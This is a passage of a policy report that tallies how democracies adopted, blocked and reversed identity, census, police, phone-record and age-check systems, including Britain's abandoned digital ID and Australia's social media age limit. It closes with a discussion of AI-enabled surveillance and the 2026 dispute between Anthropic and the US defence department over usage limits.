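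As with a vaccine certificate, checking a credential's signature need not leave a central record. Big Brother Watch (2026) objected to a possible design that would "phone home", sending a query to the issuer or an intermediary at each use. The server receiving these queries could log the time, the checker and the fact requested. Someone who used the credential three times a day, perhaps to buy wine, collect a parcel and enter a gym, would leave about 1,100 entries a year. Checkers need to know whether a credential has been cancelled, but they can download a list of cancelled credentials instead of asking about a particular person.

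### Britain's plan, from announcement to abandonment

On 26 September 2025 the UK prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that workers would need a digital ID to prove their right to work by the end of the Parliament, in 2029 at the latest. According to the government's *New digital ID scheme to be rolled out across UK*, the ID would hold a name, birth date, photograph and nationality or residency status. Nobody would have to carry it, and retired people would not need one.

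Ministers argued that the scheme would deter illegal migrants by keeping them out of work. Dunlop and Rutter, in *Andy Burnham's ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, point out that nobody explained why employers who ignored paper documents would check digital ones. They add that the plan was developed in secret, had no budget and was not in the governing party's manifesto.

Support for digital ID fell from 53 per cent in November 2024 to 31 per cent in September 2025, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Mandatory to manageable* (2026). The announcement may not explain the whole fall, since the polls were ten months apart and Starmer was unpopular. But earlier identity cards started with more support and lost it more slowly. The UK Parliament petition *Do not introduce Digital ID cards* collected 2,984,193 signatures, about one for every 18 adults.

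In January 2026 ministers dropped the requirement to hold the new ID and said that other digital proof, such as a passport with a chip, would also be accepted (Full Fact's *Is Labour on track to introduce mandatory digital IDs* (2026)). Newspapers called this a U-turn, but Starmer insisted that the checks would still be digital and mandatory.

The UK government proposed a free, voluntary digital ID in *Making public services work for you with your digital identity* (2026), a consultation that opened on 10 March. Ministers promised that police would get no new power to demand the ID and that the government would not build a single database of everything it knew about a person. They also wanted digital work checks to create an "audit trail" to help enforcement, and acknowledged that police facial recognition could draw on biometric data held by government. Big Brother Watch replied that if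 most people took up the ID, its photographs would give police a facial recognition database of almost the whole population.

The government's budget watchdog had estimated that the scheme would cost about £1.8 billion over three years. Ministers disputed that figure but gave no estimate of their own. In May the cross-party committee called the original announcement "rushed, poorly thought through", but ministers included a bill for the scheme in that month's legislative programme.

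Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer on 20 July, had worked on the identity cards of the 2000s as a junior minister. Days after Starmer announced the new scheme, Burnham warned that it might also take up a lot of time and come to nothing. His spokesperson said the scheme's money would go to priorities such as the cost of living, though Dunlop and Rutter note that none had been set aside. Building work had not started, so the new government could cancel the scheme cheaply. Phone-held identity documents were feasible by 2018, when Louisiana introduced a digital driving licence that its police accept. British ministers proposed a phone-held identity document in 2025, and Burnham's government blocked it in July 2026, before Parliament had voted on it.

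### What Britain kept

The state's existing identity services continued after the cancellation. By January 2026, more than 13 million people had used GOV.UK One Login, a single account for government services. The government is also developing a wallet app and a digital driving licence. The National Audit Office counted 47 private identity providers on the official register in June. That month the Home Office laid regulations before Parliament to let customers in England and Wales prove their age digitally when they buy alcohol.

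On 1 October 2026 the UK expanded right-to-work checks to cover individual subcontractors and other flexible workers as well as employees. The hiring business can inspect original documents, look up a foreign worker's status on a Home Office website, or pay a registered provider to check a British or Irish passport. Morgan Lewis' *Expansion of UK Right to Work Rules, Part 3* (2026), based on the draft code, explains that a business can still match a worker's face by eye, but to match it by software it must use a registered provider and keep the comparison. By late November parcel companies were facing closer scrutiny of their workers' status, according to Business Quarter's *Delivery firms face expanded employment compliance scrutiny* (2026).

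The expanded checks have the same aim as the abandoned ID, but they are only partly a substitute for it, because ministers were already preparing them when Starmer announced the ID plan. Private providers already carry out about five million work checks a year. Britain made online work checks compulsory for most foreign residents in April 2022, but they were still optional for British and Irish citizens in October 2026. Dunlop and Rutter expect all work checks to become digital eventually, which would cause trouble for people without documents. Government research found that one in ten people in England, Scotland and Wales have no valid, recognisable photo ID.

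### Switzerland's two votes

Swiss voters rejected a law on electronic identity on 7 March 2021, with 64.4 per cent against. The state would have confirmed people's details, but private companies would have issued the identity and run the system. Many opponents were digital rights campaigners who wanted an electronic identity but objected to leaving it to banks and insurers.

The government redesigned the scheme to meet that objection. The state would issue the credential itself, people would keep their data on their own phones, and use would be free and voluntary. On 28 September 2025, 50.4 per cent voted in favour, a margin of about 21,000 votes. The redesign probably explains much of the 15-point rise in support. Nearly half of voters still said no, which suggests that some of the opposition in 2021 was to electronic identity itself.

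Electronic identity for online use was feasible by 2002, when Estonia began issuing cards that supported it. In Switzerland, voters rejected a privately run version in 2021. The Swiss parliament revived the idea as a state-run system in 2024, voters approved it in 2025, and the government planned to begin issuing the identity in 2026.

### The European wallet

The European Commission proposed a common identity wallet in June 2021, and the regulation took effect in May 2024. Every member state must offer at least one wallet by the end of 2026, but citizens do not have to use one. Banks and the largest online platforms will have to accept these wallets about a year later. The regulation bans wallet providers from tracking how people use their wallets, which addresses the problem of a central log.

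In April 2026, according to the National Audit Office, Poland already had a state app with the same legal standing as its identity card, while Denmark was still moving to a national wallet. Germany planned to launch its wallet at the start of January 2027, just after the deadline. An existing national app does not meet the requirement until an accredited body has certified it against the European rules, so a reliable list of the states that met the deadline will not be available before 2027. The wallet was feasible in 2018, proposed in 2021 and mandated in 2024. For states that meet the deadline, the lag from feasibility to adoption will be eight years.

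### Ireland's Public Services Card

Ireland began issuing a Public Services Card in 2011 to people claiming welfare payments. Officials photographed each applicant and used facial recognition software to find anyone who had registered twice. Other departments then required the card for more services, including first adult passports from 2016 and driving theory tests from 2017. No law obliged people to have one. In 2017 the responsible minister, Regina Doherty, called it "mandatory but not compulsory". Newspapers reported that year that a woman in her seventies had lost about €13,000 in pension payments because she refused to register.

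In August 2019 the Data Protection Commission found that the state had no legal basis for requiring the card for services outside the welfare department. About 3.2 million people held one by then. The government appealed but settled in December 2021 and accepted that other public bodies must offer an alternative. In June 2025 the commission fined the department €550,000 over the facial templates and gave it nine months to find a valid legal basis or stop collecting them.

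The Irish card is a clear case of function creep. It resembles what Big Brother Watch feared in Britain, that separate organisations would each make decisions that together turned a voluntary ID into a compulsory one. A card with a photograph on a chip was feasible by 2001, and Ireland's was in operation in 2011, a lag of ten years. The regulator's intervention ended the card's compulsory use outside welfare in 2021.

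### Age checks on pornography

In 1998 the US Congress made it a crime for commercial websites to let children see material harmful to them, unless the sites checked ages, for example by credit card. Courts blocked the law before it took effect, and the block became final in 2009 when the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's last appeal. Germany has required age checks for pornography since 2003, but foreign sites largely ignored the rule.

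Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 required commercial pornography sites to verify that visitors were adults. Ministers postponed the start from 2018 to July 2019, then postponed it again because officials had failed to notify the European Commission. They abandoned the plan in October 2019. Parliament brought age checks back in the Online Safety Act 2023, which also covers social media that carries pornography or material promoting self-harm. Since 25 July 2025 these services have had to use methods such as face scans, photo ID or credit card checks. Online age checks were feasible by 1998, so Britain took 27 years to put them into operation.

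In the United States, Congress mandated online age checks in 1998, but the courts blocked them. States revived them 25 years later, starting with Louisiana, whose law took effect on 1 January 2023. Eight states had such a law in force a year later, about 18 by mid-January 2025 and 25 by the end of 2025, an average of eight new states a year. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law 6–3.

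| Place | What the check covers | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | Pornography | January 2023 |
| 24 other US states | Pornography | May 2023 to November 2025 |
| France | Pornography | January 2025 |
| Britain | Pornography and other harmful content | July 2025 |
| Italy | Pornography | November 2025 |
| Australia | Social media, for under-16s | December 2025 |
| Australia | Pornography | March 2026 |

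Age checks spread faster than identity cards partly because governments did not have to build anything. Websites pay for the checks, and the state keeps no register. Few politicians want to vote against a measure to protect children from pornography, and American states could copy one another's laws.

### Compliance and evasion

Many users got around the checks with virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a visitor appear to be in another country. Ofcom, the British regulator, reported that daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 before the rules took effect to more than 1.4 million in August 2025, then fell to about 900,000 by November. Visits to Pornhub from Britain nearly halved within two weeks, according to the data firm Similarweb, but that count leaves out British visitors using VPNs to appear abroad. In December Ofcom fined AVS Group £1 million for inadequate checks.

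David Lang and colleagues compared American states that had passed laws requiring pornography sites to check ages with states that had not. Three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub, which blocked users in most of these states, had fallen by 51 per cent. Searches for a large rival that did not check ages had risen by 48 per cent, and searches for VPNs by 24 per cent. The results suggest that much of the audience moved to sites that ignored the law, but searches are only a proxy for visits, and the study could not separate children from adults.

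The checks also create new collections of identity documents. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained the ID photographs of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted the photographs to appeal a decision about their age. A credential that proves only that its holder is over 18 would let services check age without collecting these documents. The European Commission has been testing an age-check app built on the same technical basis as the identity wallet.

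### Australia's minimum age for social media

Australia's parliament set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts in November 2024, and the rule took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, must take reasonable steps to keep younger children from holding accounts or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. They may not make government ID the only way to prove age, so many estimate it from users' faces or behaviour. In early results from a government trial, reported by Australia's ABC, face scans estimated age to within 18 months in 85 per cent of cases. With errors of that size, software will let in many 15-year-olds and turn away some 16-year-olds.

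In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15. The figure shows that the companies acted, but it includes duplicate and unused accounts and does not measure how many children opened new accounts with a false age.

Estimating age from a face was feasible by 2019. Australia mandated age checks for social media in 2024 and had them in operation in December 2025, a lag of six years. Other governments began to follow. Denmark's government agreed in November 2025 to seek a minimum age of 15 for social media, France's lower house voted for the same age in January 2026, and Spain's prime minister proposed 16 in February.

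## How often and how fast systems were adopted, blocked and reversed

Democracies put into use about seven in ten of the surveillance and identification systems described in the preceding sections, and later ended or cut back about a third of those. More than half of the plans they blocked were later revived. These figures come from two counts made for this report. One covers the cases already described, and the other covers the same six systems in each of six countries, chosen regardless of whether anything newsworthy happened there.

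### A tally of the cases

The tally covers national and EU systems that governments proposed or introduced from 1930 onwards, with their outcomes as of 5 December 2026. It excludes the first fingerprint files, the Buenos Aires register and Britain's 1915 identity card because women could not yet vote in those places. It counts a practice that spread through many towns or states, such as licence-plate reading in the United States, as one system, and leaves out decisions by a single city or state. It counts phone-record laws by country and does not count the EU directive behind many of them separately.

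The tally omits cards that democracies inherited from dictators or occupiers, and decisions from years when V-Dem may not have rated the country a democracy. It also omits immigration controls, because they apply to people who cannot vote, and substitutes such as Australia's expanded tax file number. Nearly all the immigration controls and substitutes went ahead, so omitting them makes democracies look somewhat more resistant than they are.

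| Type of system | In use or still in law | Ended or cut back | Blocked | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers and censuses | 11: US Social Security number (1936); Dutch population register (1938); Swedish number (1947); Danish register (1968); Danish census (1981); Dutch linked registers and number (1994–2007); French tax number (1998); Dutch census (2001); Japan's Juki Net (2002); German census (2011); Japan's My Number (2016) | 1: US wartime census disclosure (1947) | 5: US National Data Center (1968); France's SAFARI (1974); Dutch central register (1970s); German number (1976); German census with register corrections (1983) | 3: German tax number as common key; New Zealand census; US voter checks |
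| Identity systems | 5: Dutch duty to show identification (2005); India's Aadhaar (2010); French biometric file (2016); EU fingerprint cards (2021); US REAL ID (2025) | 3: British card (1952); Mauritian fingerprint store (2015); Irish services card (2021) | 13: US universal fingerprinting (1930s); Dutch card (1940); Australia Card (1987); Philippine system (1998); Canadian card (2003); Taiwanese fingerprints (2005); Australian Access Card (2007); British card (2010); French file (2012); Jamaican system (2019); Taiwanese chip card (2021); Swiss private identity (2021); British digital ID (2026) | 3: Jamaican voluntary system; Swiss state identity; EU wallet |
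| Police systems | 12: DNA databases in Britain, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, the US, Canada, Ireland and Italy (1995–2016); plate readers in Britain (2006) and the US (2020); US photo search (2016); British live facial recognition (2020) | 2: German plate checks (2008); British storage of unconvicted people's DNA (2012) | 3: Portuguese universal DNA database (2008); Australian face search (2019); German station cameras (2020) | 0 |
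| Phone records and data mining | 5: phone-record laws in Britain, France, Belgium and Australia; US Section 702 | 7: phone-record laws in Germany (2010), Austria (2014), the Netherlands (2015) and Belgium (2015 and 2021); US bulk call records (2015) and their replacement (2019) | 2: US Total Information Awareness (2003); second German phone-record law (2017) | 1: German IP address bill |
| Pandemic systems | 1: South Korean tracing law | 7: Norwegian app (2020); Israeli phone tracking (twice in 2021); French and Italian certificates (2022); British app (2023); EU certificate (2023) | 0 | 0 |
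| Online age checks | 7: pornography checks in Germany (2003), US states (from 2023), France, Britain and Italy (2025) and Australia (2026); Australian social media limit (2025) | 0 | 2: US law of 1998; British law of 2017 | 3: Danish, French and Spanish social media limits |
| Total | 41 | 20 | 25 | 10 |

Of the 86 decided cases, 61 (71 per cent) reached routine use and 25 (29 per cent) failed. Governments or courts later ended or substantially cut back 20 of the 61 (33 per cent). Seven of those 20 were pandemic measures, and without the pandemic systems the share falls to 13 of 53 (25 per cent).

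Identity systems account for just over half the failures. Of the 21 decided plans for identity systems, 8 reached routine use (38 per cent), compared with 53 of 65 for all other systems (82 per cent).

Fourteen of the 25 blocked plans (56 per cent) later came back in similar form. Six are in routine use: the Dutch duty to show identification, the Dutch number, the French biometric file, the French tax number, and age checks in Britain and the United States. Four are undecided, and the Australian and British identity cards failed a second time. The other two are the Philippine system, which returned under a president whose democratic rating is doubtful, and German station cameras, which returned in one city. The 2011 German census does not count as a revival of the 1983 plan, because it took data from the registers, while the 1983 plan would have sent census data to them.

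The tally still misses cases. The Institute for Government's *Digital ID cards* records that the British government consulted on identity cards in 1995 and planned a law, but lost office in 1997 before publishing it. Labour revived the idea in 2002. Adding that case would raise the revival share only from 56 to 58 per cent. Adoptions missing from the tally probably matter more, because people remember the refusals. New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026), a news agency report, describes Britain as a country that "has long resisted identity cards", although Britons had to hold one for more than 12 years.

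### Six systems in six countries

To reduce the bias towards famous cases, a fixed grid covers the same systems in Britain, the United States, Germany, France, the Netherlands and Australia. Each cell gives the years of routine national use, "blocked", or "no plan" if no national government is known to have proposed the system.

Some identity card entries required a judgement about what to count. Germany and France inherited compulsory cards, and both count as deployed because elected governments kept them for years, but neither has a lag of its own. The Dutch entry starts in 2005 and excludes the card that the German occupiers required everyone aged 15 or over to have from April 1941 (Anne Frank House, *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory*). Australia's entry starts in 1942, when civilians over 16 had to register by 25 March and carry the card whenever they left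 home (Victorian Collections, *Identity card, Lola Morgan, 1942*).

*Censuses of the 2020 round*, a list from the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), classes the Dutch census as register-based, the German one as combined, the French one as a rolling survey, and the British and American ones as traditional. Britain counts as a blocked case because its statistics office dropped the idea of relying on administrative data alone after concluding that "the time is not yet ripe", according to Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *ONS recommends census should go ahead in 2031*. Australia uses administrative data in its census work, which ESCAP (2022), the UN commission for Asia and the Pacific, presents as a case study. This report still classes Australia as "no plan" because UNECE's definition allows a traditional census to use registers for support.

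| System (year feasible) | Britain | United States | Germany | France | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory identity card (1915) | 1939–1952 | No plan | Inherited, in use | Inherited, ended 1955 | 2005 to now | 1942 to soon after the war |
| Register-linked census (1981) | Blocked 2025 | No plan | 2011 to now | No plan | 2001 to now | No plan |
| National plate-reader network (1979) | 2006 to now | By 2020, to now | No plan | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |
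| Police DNA database (1986) | 1995 to now | 1998 to now | 1998 to now | Not coded | 1997 to now | Not coded |
| Blanket phone-record retention (1992) | By 2014, to now | 2001–2015 | 2008–2010 | By 2021, to now | Ended 2015 | 2017 to now |
| Live facial recognition (2017) | 2020 to now | No plan | Blocked 2020 | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |

Eight of the 36 cells are uncoded because the case histories contain too little evidence to code them, and guessing would bring back the bias. Of the 28 coded cells, 20 (71 per cent) show a system that reached routine use. The share across all 36 would be 56 per cent if none of the eight uncoded systems had reached routine use and 78 per cent if all had. The true figure is probably nearer the top of that range, because all eight are police systems, and police purchases attract less attention than defeats.

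Six of the 20 deployments (30 per cent) ended: the British, French and Australian cards, and phone-record retention in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands. Governments had blocked nine plans for these systems in these countries, and five of those plans, again 56 per cent, later came back. Eight of the nine are also in the tally, so the matching percentages are only weak confirmation.

The two counts differ more on refusals. Governments made a plan in 22 of the grid's cells, and the system was in use at some point in 20 of them (91 per cent). In the tally, only 71 per cent of proposals succeeded. The grid treats a country as an adopter if it used the system once, however many other plans it rejected. A forecast of whether a particular bill will pass should therefore start from a lower figure than a forecast of whether the country will ever use the technology. In six more cells no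 government made a plan, so refusal before a formal proposal was more common in the grid than a lasting public defeat.

Some of the 28 results depend on one another. The EU directive pushed Britain, Germany, France and the Netherlands towards keeping phone records, and counting those four as one decision lowers the share ever deployed to 17 of 25, or 68 per cent. A grid of six continental European countries would probably show more adoption. Half of this grid consists of English-speaking countries, which have been slow to link registers and have resisted peacetime identity cards. Only two of the six countries have a register-linked census, while the United Nations Statistics Division's *Results from the Third UNSD Survey on the 2020 Round* (2025) puts the share of countries with one at 69 per cent in Europe, 8 per cent in the Americas and zero in Oceania.

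### Small numbers

Eight democracies in the tally run a police DNA database, and none has closed it. Taken literally, a record of 0 out of 8 would mean that the next country has no chance of closing its database, which is too confident a conclusion from eight cases. The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century, gives a more cautious estimate:

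(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Here *n* is the number of cases and *s* is the number in which the event happened. For DNA databases the estimate is (0 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 10 per cent.

The formula treats every underlying rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely before any cases are seen. It then averages those rates, giving more weight to those that make the observed record more probable. The result is the same as adding one imaginary closure and one imaginary survival to the real cases, which affects small groups most. All four coded countries in the grid have a DNA database, and the rule lowers that rate from 100 per cent to 83 (5/6). Across all 28 cells, it lowers the rate only from 71 per cent to 70 (21/30).

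The starting assumption tends to overstate the chance of rare events. A forecaster who already knows that police forces seldom give up useful databases would put the chance of closure below 10 per cent.

### Lags and unfinished cases

Fourteen of the grid's deployments have a known starting year and a separate lag. The lags are 3, 9, 9, 11, 12, 12, 16, 20, 24, 25, 27, 27, 30 and 90 years, with a median of 18. The median leaves out every country that still doesn't have the system. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, counts each unfinished case for the time it has lasted so far.

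The calculation covers 26 of the 28 coded cells, leaving out the two inherited cards. Eighteen are adoptions. For four of these, only the latest possible starting year is known, so the calculation uses that year. This gives waits of 22 years for phone records in Britain, 23 in the Netherlands and 29 in France, and 41 years for American plate readers. The other eight cells have no adoption so far. Two of them, live facial recognition in the United States and Germany, leave the calculation after year nine because the technology has been feasible for only nine years. The remaining six have gone at least 45 years without adoption.

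At each lag, the share still without the system is multiplied by the fraction of waiting countries that did not adopt that year. At three years, 1 of 26 adopted, leaving 25/26, or 96 per cent. At nine years, 2 of the remaining 25 adopted, leaving 25/26 × 23/25, or 88 per cent. The two live recognition cells then drop out, leaving 21.

| Years since feasible | Cells waiting | Adoptions | Share still without |
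|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 1 | 96% |
| 9 | 25 | 2 | 88% |
| 11 | 21 | 1 | 84% |
| 12 | 20 | 2 | 76% |
| 16 | 18 | 1 | 72% |
| 20 | 17 | 1 | 67% |
| 22 | 16 | 1 | 63% |
| 23 | 15 | 1 | 59% |
| 24 | 14 | 1 | 55% |
| 25 | 13 | 1 | 51% |
| 27 | 12 | 2 | 42% |

The median lag is 27 years when countries that have not adopted are included. It falls to 25 if the three European phone-record systems with uncertain dates began in 2006, the year of the EU directive. Leaving out the countries that have not adopted makes adoption look seven to nine years faster than it was.

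The method assumes that countries still waiting will behave like those that waited equally long and then adopted. That is doubtful for the American identity card, which has been feasible for 111 years. The overall median also combines systems with very different waiting times. All four DNA databases opened within 9 to 12 years, while one plate-reader network took 27 years and the other up to 41. A forecast for a new police tool will therefore depend more on which of these systems it resembles than on a more precise median.

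### Stricter and looser definitions

The strict definition counts a system only if a law or formal government order applied it to everyone. It excludes British plate readers and live facial recognition because they have no specific law, and DNA databases because they cover only people who have come to police attention. The loose definition counts any routine use, including voluntary or local use. It adds REAL ID in the United States, Australia's use of administrative data in its census, plate checks in German states, and live facial recognition in Frankfurt and New Orleans.

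| Definition | Ever deployed | Later ended | Median lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: compulsory for everyone | 13 of 28 (46%) | 6 of 13 (46%) | More than 45 years |
| Main: routine national use | 20 of 28 (71%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 27 years |
| Loose: any routine use | 25 of 28 (89%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 24 years |

The share of systems ever deployed is nearly twice as high under the loose definition as under the strict one, so anyone quoting a base rate for surveillance needs to say which definition it uses.

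Under the main definition, six of the 13 systems that were compulsory for everyone ended, and none of the other seven did. If the 20 deployments were independent, a split this clean would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. They are not fully independent, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The pattern still makes sense, because a law that covers everyone gives opponents something to challenge in court or repeal, which police practice often does not.

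### The Carnegie index

A larger outside count, *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2019), covers newer technology. Feldstein searched public sources on 176 countries for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, looking for AI in city-wide camera and sensor platforms, facial recognition and "smart policing". The search found at least one of these in 75 countries, including 51 per cent of advanced democracies, 41 per cent of weaker democracies, 41 per cent of electoral autocracies and 37 per cent of closed autocracies. The appendix lists 20 advanced democracies as users, which implies that the study covered about 39.

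In a 2022 update, *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, Feldstein reported that 97 countries had such systems, 52 of them democracies. If there were about as many democracies then as the 87 that V-Dem counted for 2025, roughly 60 per cent of democracies used them.

The two editions do not show a trend because their methods differ. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, the 2019 index sorted countries by an average of three democracy ratings, which classified India and Singapore as electoral democracies. The 2022 figures use V-Dem's own categories, and the essay lists social media monitoring as a fourth type of system.

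The percentages also measure something different from the grid. All six grid countries were on the 2019 list, but the grid codes only Britain as having live facial recognition in routine national use. The index records whether any documented system exists, so one city's pilot counts as much as a national network. Feldstein chose this measure because the evidence was too thin to score how heavily each country used the technology. One full-time researcher did most of the work with volunteer help, and some suppliers hid their sales while others advertised them. Eight countries, including Hungary, had signs of AI surveillance but too little proof to be listed.

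The index therefore gives a minimum for how many countries use these tools. It does not include adoption dates, so it cannot be used to calculate an adoption lag, and it omits proposals, refusals and reversals. A country that rejected a system looks the same as one whose purchases nobody has documented. The index may also overstate democracies' use relative to that of autocracies, because journalists and courts in democracies reveal more contracts.

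### Who blocked the plans

Courts, parliaments, voters and governments themselves all stopped systems in the tally, but the blocks did not last equally well.

| Who blocked the plan | Plans blocked | Later revived |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, including successors | 12 | 6 |
| Courts | 7 | 5 |
| Parliaments | 5 | 2 |
| Voters in a referendum | 1 | 1 |

The rule of succession gives a 67 per cent chance of revival after a court blocks a system (6/9) and a 43 per cent chance after a parliament does (3/7). There are too few cases to establish a difference, but one would not be surprising, because a government that loses in court can redraft the law, while one that loses in parliament usually lacks a majority.

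Three of the 12 blocks by governments came after a change of government or prime minister: those of Australia's Access Card and of Britain's cards in 2010 and 2026. All three were identity systems that needed years to build.

Courts did more to limit systems already in use, prompting 8 of the 13 reversals outside the pandemic, including five of phone-record laws. Police began four of the systems in the tally without a specific national law: plate readers in Britain and the United States, photo search in the United States, and live facial recognition in Britain. All four are still in use, despite hundreds of local cancellations in the United States. Voters have had a direct say only in Switzerland, where they rejected one electronic identity system and narrowly accepted the next.

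### Emergencies and public effort

Governments put ten of the 61 deployed systems into use during a war or the pandemic, and nine of those ten have ended, compared with 11 of the other 51 (22 per cent). Seven of the nine were pandemic measures, so most of the contrast comes from one event, and the evidence covers only two emergencies. It also does not apply well to terrorism, which has no agreed end. The American bulk collection of call records, for example, began after the attacks of 2001 and lasted 14 years.

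Plans also fail more often when they need the public's cooperation. Governments or their opponents blocked 13 of 21 decided plans for identity systems (62 per cent), most of which needed people to apply, enrol or carry something. They blocked 10 of 48 decided plans (21 per cent) for registers, police systems and phone records, which mostly require nothing from the public. One of those ten, the German census of 1983, did need people to fill in a form.

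Online age checks are an exception. They require adults to prove their age, yet only two of nine decided plans failed. Websites pay for these checks and people who object can avoid the sites, whereas an identity card applies to everyone and a government must pay for it over several years. The effort required of the public may therefore matter less than how long a plan is exposed to cost overruns and elections before it starts.

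Systems that require no action from the public can still be reversed after adoption. Of 12 phone-record and data-mining systems that reached routine use, seven later ended, five of them after a court ruling against a national law.

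## What the record implies for AI-enabled surveillance

Most earlier surveillance systems needed money, staff, newly collected data, a cooperative public or a law, and the lack of any one could delay or stop a plan. AI reduces some of these needs much more than others, so the base rates will give better forecasts for some tools than for others.

### The five brakes

Cost eroded support for Britain's identity cards in the 2000s and ended New Zealand's full census survey. AI saves little on hardware, because someone still has to buy, mount and power each camera, but it makes existing cameras more useful. Project NOLA turned a private camera network in New Orleans into a live facial recognition system. Flock lets police search its pictures for a vehicle by describing it in ordinary words instead of typing a plate number. In *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Olvera, 2024),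 the economist Martin Beraja says AI surveillance offers the deterrent effect of a patrol without the expense. British police using live facial recognition don't yet avoid that expense, because officers have to wait near the cameras to make arrests.

Of the constraints that slow surveillance, AI has eased the shortage of human analysts most. An analyst who spent five seconds on each message would need about 35 working weeks to read a million, and a language model can do it in hours. Schneier (2023), a security researcher, predicted that AI would do for spying (learning what people say) what the internet had done for surveillance (recording where they go and whom they contact). In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of support for Hamas. MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs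 could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026) cites studies in which language models matched pseudonymous forum accounts to LinkedIn profiles and inferred users' locations, incomes and ages. Agencies still want people to check the results. In October 2025 Wired reported that the immigration agency ICE planned to hire nearly 30 contractors to monitor social media around the clock.

AI also reduces the need to collect new data. In 2025, US officials checked voters' citizenship by linking two sets of records, without a new questionnaire. In February 2026, the head of the AI company Anthropic pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the government can also buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can automatically combine them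 into a picture of anyone's life, for the whole population. Officials don't count such purchases as surveillance, according to Just Security, a law and policy site.

In the tally, plans that needed the public's cooperation failed most often. Facial recognition removes much of that need because it works with photographs people have already given for passports, licences and visas. An ICE agent can use the Mobile Fortify app to identify someone in the street, which once required an identity card. People can still evade a system they can't refuse, as British users did by using VPNs to avoid age checks.

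Where courts require a law for surveillance, AI surveillance needs one too, but many existing laws let agencies hold records without limiting how they analyse them. Germany is stricter. In February 2023 its Constitutional Court struck down rules in Hesse and Hamburg that let police analyse their databases automatically, because combining lawfully held files can reveal far more than each file does alone. Hesse rewrote its law that year and kept the software. The EU requires a national law for live scanning, but police can search recorded footage a few hours later under lighter rules and learn much the same.

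### A supplier refuses

Few companies can build the most capable AI models, so a supplier might limit how governments use them, a check that most earlier systems lacked. In 2020, Apple and Google's rules for phone software pushed Britain to give up its centralised contact-tracing app. Anthropic tried to act as a similar check on the US Defense Department.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) show that the defence department's terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, since it could neither see how the department used the model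 nor switch it off.

In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that some mass surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI, so a promise to obey the law was not enough.

The government's main argument was about who should decide how the military uses AI. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic that no other supplier would hold a veto over the department. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to President Trump, that armed forces can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans,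 "which is illegal". Both sides could be sincere if the department did not count analysing purchased records as surveillance.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, the department would either label the company a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The law he later cited dates from 2010 and concerns sabotage by an adversary.

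That same day OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) says the deal allows "all lawful purposes" but rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that this wording did not cover data bought from brokers. On 2 March the two sides added a clause that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data. Tech Policy Press asks what "deliberate" and "intentional" mean for Americans whose details happen to be in a large dataset. OpenAI supplies the models only through the cloud and runs its own filters on them, which it says lets it check that the department respects the limits.

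DefenseScoop (2026) reported that by 1 May eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational use". That phrase allows the Pentagon to analyse purchased records unless a company's contract separately limits this, as OpenAI's does.

Two courts reached opposite conclusions about the punishment. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The day after the department signed the designation, it was still negotiating with Anthropic, and an under secretary wrote that the two sides were "very close". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that weighing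 the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Neither court had to decide whether AI analysis of Americans' data would be lawful.

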